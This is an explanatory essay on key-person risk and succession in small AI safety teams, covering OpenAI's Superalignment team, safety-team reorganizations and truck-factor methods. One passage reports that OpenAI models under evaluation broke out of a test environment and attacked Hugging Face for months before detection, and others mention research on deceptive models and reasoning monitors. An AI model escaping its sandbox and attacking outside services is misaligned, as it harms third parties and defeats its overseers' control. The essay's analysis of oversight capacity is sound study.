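# Key-person risk and succession in small AI safety teams

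## What a small safety team does and how its capacity is lost

Key-person risk combines the chance that an organization loses someone it cannot easily replace with the harm that loss would do. In AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, these people test models, judge whether the results are reassuring, and sometimes have the power to stop a release. They tend to work in small teams, so one resignation can leave a job with nobody to do it, and the gap may go unnoticed until the job needs doing.

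A small safety team's work depends on who employs it. In AI companies, alignment researchers look for ways to make a model do what its developers intend, while other staff test each new model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Google (2026) describes how staff evaluate a wide range of risks before a model or product launches, decide whether the existing safeguards suffice, and send the launch to expert reviewers. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, run their own evaluations. Among the nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research test AI companies' models, and Redwood Research develops ways to use a model safely even when nobody can fully trust it.

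Few people work in AI safety. In September 2025 AI safety organizations had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff, up from about 400 three years earlier. About 600 worked on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. Britain's AI Security Institute had around 75 people on this work, METR about 30, Apollo about 20 and Redwood 10. More than half of the roughly 70 technical groups had five people or fewer. These figures are rough and probably too low, because they leave out many university researchers and a number of Chinese groups.

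Headcounts inside the companies are even less reliable. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Reports from 2026 put OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three, yet the 2025 count gave OpenAI only 15 technical safety researchers. Most of that gap probably comes from different definitions of safety work, which can include alignment research, adversarial testing, user protection and policy. A department of 200 still divides into small groups, so a large company can have the same key-person problem as a five-person nonprofit. OpenAI's Mission Alignment group, for example, had six members when the company dissolved it in February 2026, according to 苗 (2026), in *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*.

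### Skill, authority and access

A team's oversight capacity is its ability to notice that an AI system or a piece of research is unsafe or wrong, and to get something done about it. This takes skill, authority, and access to the models, to enough computing power to test them, and to internal information such as training plans and launch dates. Having plenty of one of these three does not make up for lacking another. An oversight function is a job that must be done, whoever does it, such as checking whether a new model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus.

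Suppose the team's only virologist leaves. The remaining engineers can still run the test and report a score, but they cannot tell whether the model's instructions would work in a laboratory or merely sound right.

Now suppose the virologist stays and finds that the recipe works, but a product executive decides on the release and has no duty to wait for her. She writes a memo, and the model ships anyway. She still has her skill and access, but the safety function has ended because her findings have no effect on the release.

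Suppose a member of the safety team can stop any release but can examine only the finished product, which the developers have trained to refuse questions about viruses. She sees only refusals and never learns what the model would do for someone who got around that training, so she has no grounds to stop the release.

Outside testers often face a version of this problem. A nonprofit generally works with what the developer agrees to share, and if it dislikes the results, it can complain or publish. A company's own safety staff can hold all three parts, which is why losing one of those people can be so damaging.

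A key person is someone whose loss would leave at least one oversight function with nobody able or allowed to perform it. Seniority is a poor guide to who is a key person. A junior engineer may be the only one able to keep the testing software running, and a vice president with no special technical skill may be the only one allowed to delay a launch.

### Departure, burnout and reorganization

The familiar way for a safety team to lose capacity is for people to leave. A former OpenAI researcher told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the company's staff who had worked on the safety of AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, had left by August 2024. This is one insider's estimate, and departures of senior leaders are easier to check. 苗 counts six senior safety leaders who left OpenAI in two years, the latest being Johannes Heidecke, head of the safety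 systems team, in July 2026.

The damage from these departures depends partly on where people went. Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team that OpenAI dissolved in 2024, and Andrea Vallone, who had founded a research team on model policy, both went to Anthropic. Miles Brundage and Steven Adler left for nonprofit work on AI safety. The field as a whole therefore kept their skill, although OpenAI lost it. They also lost the authority and access they had at OpenAI, so they can criticize its releases but no longer have a say in them.

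Burnout reduces a team's capacity even when nobody leaves, so a manager would not see the loss on a staff list. An exhausted reviewer still has the title, the log-in and the right to object, but stops doing the slow parts of the job, such as reading the two-hundredth test transcript as carefully as the first or arguing about the launch date yet again.

Public evidence on burnout in safety teams is thin. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) lists burnout among the troubles of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, but it refers to the laboratory as a whole. The closest evidence on safety staff is a statement by Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, which 苗 quotes. Chen wrote that the company trains models much faster than before and releases them on much shorter cycles, so coordinating safety work has become a bigger problem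 than ever. This describes a heavier workload, not necessarily burnout. The workload falls hardest on any function that only one person can perform, because nobody else can share it.

Of the ways a team loses capacity, reorganization is the easiest for outsiders to misread, because it can remove authority or access while everyone stays employed. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays that senior staff in existing teams took over the work by subject, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk, and that apparently nobody lost a job. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. A spokesperson told TNW that the leaders of these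 areas all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

The two accounts agree on the division by subject but leave open whether anyone below the head of safety is still responsible for the overall judgment that a model is too dangerous to release. TNW makes a decent case for the new arrangement, arguing that a central risk team's warnings can end up filed and not acted on, and that analysts who sit beside the engineers are closer to what they assess. OpenAI also slowed its next model in early August, after the change, when it found that the model's cyber abilities had reached what the company calls a critical threshold. Somebody there therefore still had the power to hold a model back, but OpenAI had not said who, which makes that power hard to protect in the next reorganization.

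In August 2026, Google announced that it would move its AI Responsibility team, roughly 90 people, from DeepMind to Global Affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests Google's models for risks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and let them see less of what the developers of Gemini, Google's main family of models, were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down, according to a summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting in Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026).

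Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, reports that Helen King, the DeepMind vice president who leads the team, replied that its work would not change and that it would keep its access to DeepMind, its computing resources and its headcount. If that holds, the staff's fear will prove wrong. But when Google moved its Responsible AI researchers into DeepMind in April 2024, Google's *Building for our AI future* said the purpose was "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled." If being close helped then, it would be odd for the 2026 move away from DeepMind to do no harm. King's reported assurances about access and resources also don't settle whether the team can delay a Gemini release.

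Safety teams often lose capacity in more than one way at once. Heidecke left OpenAI just as the company merged safety and research under a new vice president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Chen presented the merger as a way to involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models and releases, and it may do that. But the safety organization also changed its leader and its place in the hierarchy in the same month, so neither could provide continuity while the other changed.

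### Passing on skill and passing on power

Succession in an oversight function means that someone else takes it over with its skill, authority and access intact. The replacement has to be hired, learn to do the job, and be given the authority to do it.

Learning to do the work takes a long time because much of what an experienced person knows is tacit knowledge, which they use without having written it down. Some of it they could not write down. The most valuable part is usually judgement, the ability to decide well when no written rule gives the answer. A safety researcher needs it to tell whether a model passed a test because it is safe or because the test was poor. Employers value something similar in researchers generally. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), the leading scientists who move between AI companies bring "judgment about which ideas to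 pursue" and experience of running enormous experiments. The company they leave has to develop that judgement and experience again in someone else.

Training cannot give a successor the authority to stop a release. An executive can grant that authority in an afternoon and revoke it just as quickly. A departing team lead who has spent a year preparing a deputy may still see it go to a different department, or lapse because no document attached it to the post.

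Samo Burja, who writes about how institutions rise and decay, built his essay *The Succession Problem* around this distinction. He argues that an organization outlives the person who shaped it only if the successor gets both the power to run it and the skill to run it well. One reader fairly objected that the essay offers no real handovers to check this claim against, so it is more useful for its vocabulary than as evidence. Another reader pointed out that many small groups, such as most church congregations, don't depend on a strong leader because their members' shared beliefs keep them effective.

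That second objection has some force for safety teams, whose members often join out of conviction. Five committed researchers may well keep testing models after their lead has gone, but their conviction does not give them the right to delay a launch or to see a model that the company has decided not to show them. A third reader raised the case in which the person a small team trained to take over leaves instead. This is a real possibility in the market for AI researchers, since the training that prepares a good successor also makes that person attractive to other employers.

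These losses will matter more once AI systems do much of the research themselves. Axios reported in June 2026 that many in the industry expect models to begin improving themselves soon, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The volume of research would then grow with computing power, while the number of people able to check it would grow only as fast as teams can hire and train them. Each checker would be responsible for more work, and a flawed result could shape the next model before a replacement had learned the job. Slow detection is already a problem. In 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to TNW, this went on for months before anyone caught it. No one has traced the delay to a departure, and the Preparedness team still existed at the time, but a team with a vacancy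 is unlikely to have caught it sooner.

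## How OpenAI's Superalignment team came apart

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which was to carry out the company's plan for AI systems that do research faster than people can check it. The team had two leaders, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In May 2024 both men resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI dissolved the team. The team had already been short of computing power for months, and Sutskever had stopped working there half a year earlier, so its end seems to have been more than a simple key-person failure.

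### A plan that ran on computing power

Developers align today's models largely by training them to give answers that people rate highly. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever argued that this method would fail for a system much smarter than its raters, because they could no longer tell good work from bad. They gave themselves four years to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human and run it at enormous scale to work out how to align its smarter successors.

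The team planned to check the automated researcher by having AI models help people evaluate other models, and by searching automatically for bad behavior and for signs of trouble in a model's inner workings. It also planned to train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to test whether its tools would catch them.

Leike gave practical details that month in an interview with Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team had about 20 people and might have 30 by the end of the year. He doubted that it would pass 100 within the four years, because the automated researchers were to do most of the work. He said the aim was to "turn compute into alignment". A shortage of compute (computing power) would therefore hurt this team more than most.

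OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Leike told Filan that this included chips on order as well as those in use, and called it the largest single investment in alignment so far. When Filan asked whether the team's allocation would keep pace as OpenAI acquired more computing power, Leike said it depended on how things went. He was "pretty optimistic" that the team could get more if it had a good use for it.

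The team was also weak from the start because of how OpenAI had divided its alignment work. Half of an earlier alignment team worked on current models, and the other half worked on problems that only future models would pose. After ChatGPT became popular, the first half's work, which improved OpenAI's products, spread across the company until it occupied what Leike guessed was more than a hundred people. The second half became Superalignment. By mid-2023, the alignment work that didn't serve a product depended on about 20 people and whatever resources their two leaders could get for them.

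### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team published its best-known result in December 2023. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a weak supervisor can bring out the full abilities of a much stronger student. They had no superhuman system for people to supervise, so they used a small AI model as the supervisor and a large one as the student.

They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained the large model on those flawed labels. To find out the best the large model could do, they also trained a copy of it on correct answers, and they called that copy's score the ceiling. Their measure was the share of the gap that the student closed:

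performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 70% has recovered half the gap, while one that copies all the small model's answers, including the wrong ones, has recovered none of it.

The students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained by a GPT-2-level model. That rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues changed the training to reward GPT-4 for keeping its confident answers when they conflicted with the weak labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% of it when the two models were close in size.

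The method did badly on the third task, which matters most for alignment. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and companies use such predictions to train their assistants. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues concluded that training from human ratings would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They also warned that their setup might make the method look better than it is, because the large models had already been trained on a great deal of human-level work, whereas nobody has written superhuman work to train a future model on.

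This was a respectable start on one part of the plan, and it was unusually easy to repeat elsewhere. The experiment works with any pair of models, and the team released its code. Outsiders could repeat it on smaller models, but only researchers inside OpenAI could repeat it with GPT-4 or with the company's private data on which answers people preferred.

### The board crisis and the refused requests

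A month before the paper came out, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and told Altman the news. The staff rebelled, Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever lost his board seat and never came back to work, though he did not formally leave until May. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with about half a dozen people familiar with the team. They denied reports that Sutskever had continued to lead it remotely, and said he had no access to its work and no part in directing it after November.

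Those sources also said that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its computing power. If so, he was a key person in the strict sense, because the team relied on him to get resources. This was riskier than outsiders could have known, because the team depended on goodwill between Sutskever and Altman, the chief executive. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports Sutskever's testimony that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, which means he was already considering it when OpenAI launched the team.

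The team also lost allies on the board in the crisis. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, told Goldman that three board members focused on AGI safety lost their seats. Rosie Campbell, another former employee, testified that she worried because their replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). This was a common-cause loss, in which one event removes several people or powers at once. A deputy for Sutskever inside the team would not have restored the board seats.

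Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the company's ordinary computing budget, which executives reset every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budgets, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

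Five sources said that the shortage of computing power got worse after the board crisis, while one said that it had plagued the team from the start. These accounts are largely consistent, since a shortage can only get worse if it already exists. All of these people spoke anonymously, and researchers nearly always want more computing power than they have. But these sources specifically complained that the team was asking for less than the company had publicly promised and still not getting it. One said that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, though Kahn does not report what those were.

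Leike resigned on May 17, 2024, two days after Sutskever left. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time. He also said that for the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fast Company Middle East suggests that his quarrel with Altman began before the crisis, noting that he did not sign the staff letter demanding Altman's return. This is weak evidence, since he could have had other reasons for not signing.

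OpenAI told the about 25 people left on the team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team's work into its broader research. The reports from May were written the week it happened, so they are better evidence for when the team ended than Campbell's testimony, which puts it in late 2024.

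Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that the company had to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model." They stressed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean much more effort on testing the models OpenAI was building and less on theories about how to make far stronger ones safe. That may be a sensible use of a safety budget, but it differs from the job OpenAI had given the team ten months earlier.

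### What OpenAI says it promised

OpenAI has never conceded that it broke the 20% pledge, and the wording leaves open whether it did. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team how the 20% would be calculated. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little compute until mid-2026 without breaking the pledge.

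In July 2024 a group of senators asked OpenAI what share of its computing power it was giving to safety research if it did not plan to honor its 20% pledge (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that the company would continue to honor the pledge, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman then wrote in a post, which NDTV reproduced under the same headline, that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

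Altman is partly right. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said that many teams would contribute, so it never promised Superalignment all of the 20%. However, OpenAI reserved that computing power for aligning superintelligence and described the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work. If "safety efforts" now include that work, OpenAI can meet the pledge with computing power it would have used anyway.

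### Schulman's three months

OpenAI had a successor for Leike in John Schulman, a co-founder who had led the training that turned a raw model into ChatGPT. Futurism reports that Schulman was already in charge of alignment for products when OpenAI promoted him to its lead safety position. The Decoder's *John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder and key ChatGPT developer, leaves for Anthropic* says only that he was "set to take over" from Leike. Schulman left in August, about three months after Leike.

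It would be hard to find someone more skilled than Schulman for the job, but he took over Leike's responsibilities after OpenAI had decided to break up the team, so he didn't have the group Leike had relied on to meet them. The job may not have suited him either. In his farewell message he wrote that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and "return to hands-on technical work", which suggests that being OpenAI's head of alignment had left him little time for research.

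Schulman also wrote, "I'm not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI," and added that its leaders had been very committed to investing in it. Farewell messages are weak evidence. In his, in May, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely and gave no hint of the case he had spent a year assembling against its chief executive. OpenAI's exit agreements had also restricted criticism until that spring. But they did not require anyone to praise the company, and what Schulman did next fits his account.

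Schulman stayed at Anthropic for only five months. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, could not establish why he left. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said the company was sad to see him go but supported his decision, according to Engadget's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman has left Anthropic after less than a year*. Murati was one of the executives involved in refusing Superalignment's requests, so Schulman probably would not have gone to work for her if he had left OpenAI in anger over those refusals.

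Schulman and Leike may both have been telling the truth. Schulman's experience came mainly from aligning products, which OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to fund, while Leike's came from research on systems that did not exist yet. Schulman's exit is therefore weak evidence about whether Leike's team had enough support. It also shows that a well-qualified successor can leave quickly for his own reasons, so a succession plan that names only one person offers little protection.

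### Where the people and the work went

Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024, reducing their number from about 30 to about 16. He had left in April and was a public critic of the company, but he still had friends working on safety there. He counted AGI safety staff across OpenAI, so his 30 were not the same group as the 25 on the Superalignment team. OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its safety record and welcomed debate, but did not give a count of its own.

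Kokotajlo thought that people were "individually giving up" as the company turned toward products, though he admitted that he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons. He also described a chilling effect on publishing research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what researchers could publish. A researcher who can't publish a worrying finding loses one of the few ways to make colleagues act on it.

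Departures can be counted more firmly for the part of the team that wrote the weak-to-strong paper, which names ten primary authors, plus Leike and Sutskever. Goldman's list of leavers includes Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a list that an Effective Altruism Forum reader compiled around the time of Leike's exit, adds Pavel Izmailov and Leopold Aschenbrenner. By late summer, at least half of the primary authors had left, along with both leaders. Burns was the biggest loss for this line of research because he had been leading it, as Leike had told Filan.

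Sutskever helped start a new company, NBC DFW reported. Leike joined Anthropic and announced on X that his new team would study weak-to-strong generalization, automated alignment research and ways for AI to help people supervise AI, a plan close to the Superalignment team's.

Some of the work also continued at OpenAI. Kokotajlo said that several of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. In 2026 an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon wrote that the alignment team still existed, that he was on it, and that it was among the company's largest and most compute-rich research programs. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* reproduces the exchange. Roon said the work included looking for deceptive behavior, getting models to confess to misconduct, and monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. He considered this as relevant to catastrophic risk as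 anything Superalignment had done. He was defending his own team, but he is well placed to know what it works on.

If roon is right about the computing power, OpenAI eventually gave its alignment researchers much of what Leike had lacked. That would help the work, but it came too late for the people who had left. Roon's explanation for the closures is that "specific teams dissolving usually has more to do with people than functions". On this view, OpenAI built Superalignment around Sutskever and Leike and saw no need for a separate team after they left.

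The weak-to-strong research also continued outside both companies, partly because anyone could repeat the basic experiment. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supplied some of the missing theory. It gives mathematical limits on how much a strong model's errors can shrink or grow under a weak teacher. For one class of problems, it proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms the teacher by at least the amount they disagree. It recommends choosing a weak teacher that is accurate and whose confidence matches its accuracy, and not training the student on the teacher's labels for too long. Burns and colleagues had found in 2023 that their students improved at first, then got worse as they began to copy their teachers' mistakes.

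### Which loss came first

The team first lost access to computing power. It was already short of computing power by the autumn of 2023, and had been since it was formed if Kahn's dissenting source is right. It lost authority next, in November, when Sutskever stopped working and the board lost its members most concerned with safety. The team kept most of its skill until the end. A few researchers had left by the spring of 2024, but about 25 people were still on the team when OpenAI closed it.

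This order of events is evidence against the simple key-person explanation, that the team closed because two leaders left and nobody else could do their jobs. OpenAI could have put Schulman in charge of the existing team, kept its 25 members together and fixed its budget, but it chose not to. Kokotajlo's count suggests that the larger loss of skill came after the closure. Nobody has shown that the closure caused it, but people who join a company to work on one problem have less reason to stay once the team for that problem is gone.

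Losing a key person still played a part, but a narrower one than the headlines implied. Nobody else on the team could persuade OpenAI's leaders to provide computing power as Sutskever could, but this only made him irreplaceable because the company had left so much to persuasion. It had publicly promised a percentage of its computing power without setting a yearly amount, naming a budget or giving anyone the right to insist on it. With those in place, the team might have survived Sutskever's absence, and Leike would have had one less reason to resign. He might have left anyway, since his disagreement with OpenAI's leaders was about more than computing power.

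The dates fit a failure of support better than the loss of Sutskever alone, because the team was already short of computing power before he lost his influence in November 2023. His loss of influence then seems to have made the shortage worse. OpenAI's internal allocation records could settle the question, but the company has not published them. Anyone watching only for resignations would have seen little wrong before the spring of 2024, but the team's refused requests for computing power had been a warning sign for months.

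## Finding where a team depends on one person, and the odds of a gap

Only Sutskever could get the Superalignment team its computing power, but nobody could have learned that from the staff list. To find that kind of dependence before somebody leaves, a manager has to look at what each person does and ask who else could do it. The standard measure in software engineering is the truck factor, the smallest number of people whose loss would put a project in serious trouble. It is a good place to start, but a safety team that relied on it alone could miss its worst gaps.

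### The truck factor

In 1994 someone posted a fictitious death notice for Guido van Rossum, the creator of the programming language Python, on the project's mailing list. The writer had just come from a meeting where the main objection to Python was that it depended on one man. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, tell this story to introduce a way of calculating the truck factor from a project's own history. Their method uses Git, a system that records who changed each file of a program and when. It has five steps:

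1. List the source files in the latest version, leaving out documentation, images and code borrowed from other projects.
2. Merge accounts that belong to the same person, by matching email addresses and names that differ by at most one character.
3. Trace every change to each file, even if somebody has renamed it.
4. Score how well each developer knows each file, and count the high scorers as its authors.
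5. Remove the developer who is an author of the most files. Repeat until fewer than half the files have an author left. The number of people removed is the truck factor.

The score in step 4 comes from a formula that other researchers had fitted to experiments:

authorship = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number that everyone else has made. A developer counts as an author if their score is at least 3.293 and more than three-quarters of the highest score for that file.

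Suppose Maya creates a file and changes it 10 times, Omar changes it 20 times and Lena fixes one line. Their scores are 5.04, 5.78 and 2.35, so only Maya and Omar count as authors. If they both leave, the file counts as abandoned, even though Lena has worked on it.

Removing the most prolific author each time is a shortcut, because checking every group of people would take far too long on a large project. This shortcut can miss a smaller group whose loss would do the same damage.

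Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. About a third had a truck factor of 1, and nearly a third had a truck factor of 2. Linux had the highest, at 57. But a project's truck factor depends heavily on which files are counted. Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs, had a truck factor of 250 with its thousands of volunteer-written installation recipes included, and 2 without them.

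The researchers then asked the projects' developers whether the results were right and got usable replies from 62 projects. Leaving out unclear answers, developers of 84% of the projects agreed at least partly that the method had found the main developers, but only 53% agreed at least partly that losing those people would put the project in trouble. Most who disagreed said somebody else could take over, and a few projects had already survived such a loss.

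That confidence makes sense for open-source software, where anyone can read the code and volunteer. A safety team can't draw on volunteers this way, because a replacement needs permission to see an unreleased model, and volunteers can't give themselves the authority to stop a launch.

The developers also complained that the method keeps crediting a founder who stopped contributing long ago and treats every file as equally important. One developer objected that the main loss when people leave a project is institutional memory, which no automatic system can measure unless all the project's communication is public.

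### What written records miss

Jabrayilzade, Evtikhiev and colleagues (2022) address that last complaint in *Bus Factor In Practice* (the bus factor is another name for the truck factor). They give the example of a senior engineer who leads a team, writes hardly any code, and spends the day reviewing other people's work and discussing designs. This engineer may understand the project better than anyone, but a method that only counts changes to files would rate them as unimportant. They cite an earlier comparison of 35 open-source projects, about a third of which had key people whose contributions did not appear in the code records.

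A survey asked 269 engineers how knowledge of a project arises and spreads. They ranked writing code first and reviewing it second, with meetings and chat further down. About three-quarters thought this knowledge fades. The median estimate was that a person forgets half of what they know about a file after four months, though answers varied widely.

Jabrayilzade and colleagues then tried to improve the calculation. Their method gave a reviewer half as much credit as the person who wrote the change, added some credit for meetings, and halved all credit about every five months. They tested it on 13 projects at JetBrains, a software company, and compared the results with what the staff said. Its estimate of the truck factor was off by 5.46 people on average, compared with 5.80 for the method of Avelino and colleagues. On the eight projects where staff had named the key engineers, the two methods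 picked the same people in seven, and they found only 39% of the people the staff had named. Incomplete review records partly explain this. The test was small, but the poor result is a good reason to ask staff who the key people are.

A safety team's records might not show the person who reads every draft risk report and asks whether the model could tell it was being tested. Her contribution may be one comment in a margin, or a conversation that nobody wrote down. A manager can find her by asking each team member, in private, whom they consult when a result looks odd. If the same name keeps coming up, the team should list giving second opinions on doubtful results as a separate function.

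The engineers also warned that these lists can do harm. People named as key may start to feel irreplaceable, and people left off may feel undervalued. Staff who learn that their project is fragile may leave it. One engineer suggested showing the full results only to managers, which is hard to do in a team of five. Listing each job and who can do it, without ranking anyone, avoids some of these problems.

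### A coverage table

Two of the engineers whom Jabrayilzade and colleagues interviewed thought that teams of fewer than six to eight people have little need of a tool, because everyone can see what the others do. A team that small can write down its functions by hand in an afternoon. The result is a coverage table, which sets oversight functions against people and records who can perform each one now. Here is one for an invented team of five:

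| Function | A | B | C | D | E | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing for dangerous capabilities | yes | yes | yes | | | 3 |
| 2. Reading test transcripts | yes | | | | | 1 |
| 3. Checking AI-written research | yes | yes | | | | 2 |
| 4. Interpretability audits (examining a model's inner workings) | | | yes | | | 1 |
| 5. Writing risk reports | | yes | yes | yes | | 3 |
| 6. Power to halt a release | yes | | | | | 1 |

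E is still in training and cannot yet perform any function alone, so E's column is empty.

We can find the truck factor by treating functions as files and repeatedly removing the person who holds the most. A holds four functions, so we remove A first, and the others can still cover four of the six. B and C now hold three each, so we remove B next. C and D can still cover three functions, which is half and so not yet below the threshold. Removing C leaves only the risk reports covered, which is below it. The truck factor is therefore 3, which seems safe for a team of five.

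Yet if A alone resigns, nobody can read transcripts properly or stop a release. If C resigns, the interpretability audits end. The 50% rule hides this because the power to halt a release counts as only one-sixth of the team's work, even though the other five functions may achieve very little without it. Most engineers in the JetBrains survey thought a project would be in trouble before it had lost 20% of its files. Under a 20% rule, the same team would have a truck factor of 1, because losing A would remove two of its six functions.

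The most useful number for a safety team is the smallest number of people covering any essential function. Here that number is one, and the table also shows where to train or appoint someone.

A person should get a "yes" in the table only if she could do the job tomorrow without contacting the person who usually does it. She needs the skill, the authority and the access. A deputy who has watched ten interpretability audits but never run one doesn't qualify, nor does an expert without a log-in. Since knowledge fades, it helps to record when each person last did the job alone.

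The surveyed engineers ranked projects that stall when somebody is ill or on vacation as the second most common of seven teamwork problems. A manager can check the table by listing the work that waited for A during A's last two weeks off.

A row with three names can also depend on one person. If all three capability testers get their computing power through the same vice president, the team needs a row for obtaining computing power, with one name in it. Superalignment had about 25 people in the spring of 2024 but would have had nobody in that row.

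### The odds of a gap

Suppose that each holder of a function has a 25% chance of leaving in any year, and that holders leave independently of one another. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance each year of a common-cause loss, such as a reorganization, that removes all of them at once. These rates are illustrative and describe no real team. With p for each person's chance of leaving, c for the chance of a common-cause loss and n for the number of holders, the chance of losing every holder is:

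chance of a gap = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

Over two years without replacements, p rises from 25% to 43.75% and c from 10% to 19%. The formula then gives these results:

| Holders | One year, independent exits only | One year, with common-cause loss | Two years, independent exits only | Two years, with common-cause loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 32.5% | 43.8% | 54.4% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 15.6% | 19.1% | 34.5% |
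| 3 | 1.6% | 11.4% | 8.4% | 25.8% |

If people leave only for their own reasons, a function with three holders has a 1.6% chance of losing them all within a year. The common-cause loss raises that chance to 11.4%. Adding a second holder still halves the risk, but a third lowers it by only about four more percentage points, and no number of holders can bring it below 10%. After adding a second holder, a manager would usually do better to protect the team's budget and powers, or to place one holder in another part of the organization, than to add more holders.

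An estimate of 10% a year looks low for OpenAI, which dissolved or divided up three safety teams between May 2024 and July 2026. A stable nonprofit might face less risk of reorganization, though it could lose a funder.

The invented team's truck factor is misleading. The team reaches the 50% threshold only if A, B and C all leave. If people leave independently, then by the same arithmetic the chance of that within a year is 1.6%, but the chance that A or C leaves, ending at least one function, is 44%.

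A manager also needs to know how long a gap will last. Suppose the only holder of a function stays four years on average, which matches a 25% yearly chance of leaving, and that it takes 18 months to hire a successor and teach them the job. The function is then covered for four years out of every five and a half:

share of time uncovered = 1.5 ÷ (4 + 1.5) = 27%

One engineer told Jabrayilzade and colleagues of a three-year search for a suitable hire, so eighteen months may not be too pessimistic. If a trained deputy could take over within three months, the share would fall to 6%. Managers also have more control over how long a handover takes than over whether people stay for a decade.

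The average also makes the problem look milder than it would feel, because the 27% comes as a single 18-month gap. A company that releases a major model every four months would release four or five in that time.

### How often people leave AI companies

Published turnover figures for AI companies are imperfect, and some come from firms with an interest in the market, such as SignalFire, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and helps them recruit. SignalFire (2025) found that 80% of employees at Anthropic were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If employees left at a constant rate, these companies lost about 11%, 12%, 18% and 20% of those remaining each year, respectively.

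SignalFire took its data from self-written LinkedIn profiles and counted all employees, not just researchers. The people it followed had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. SignalFire's next report (2026) put engineer attrition at 12 large technology companies at about 9%, but gave no new retention figures for the AI companies.

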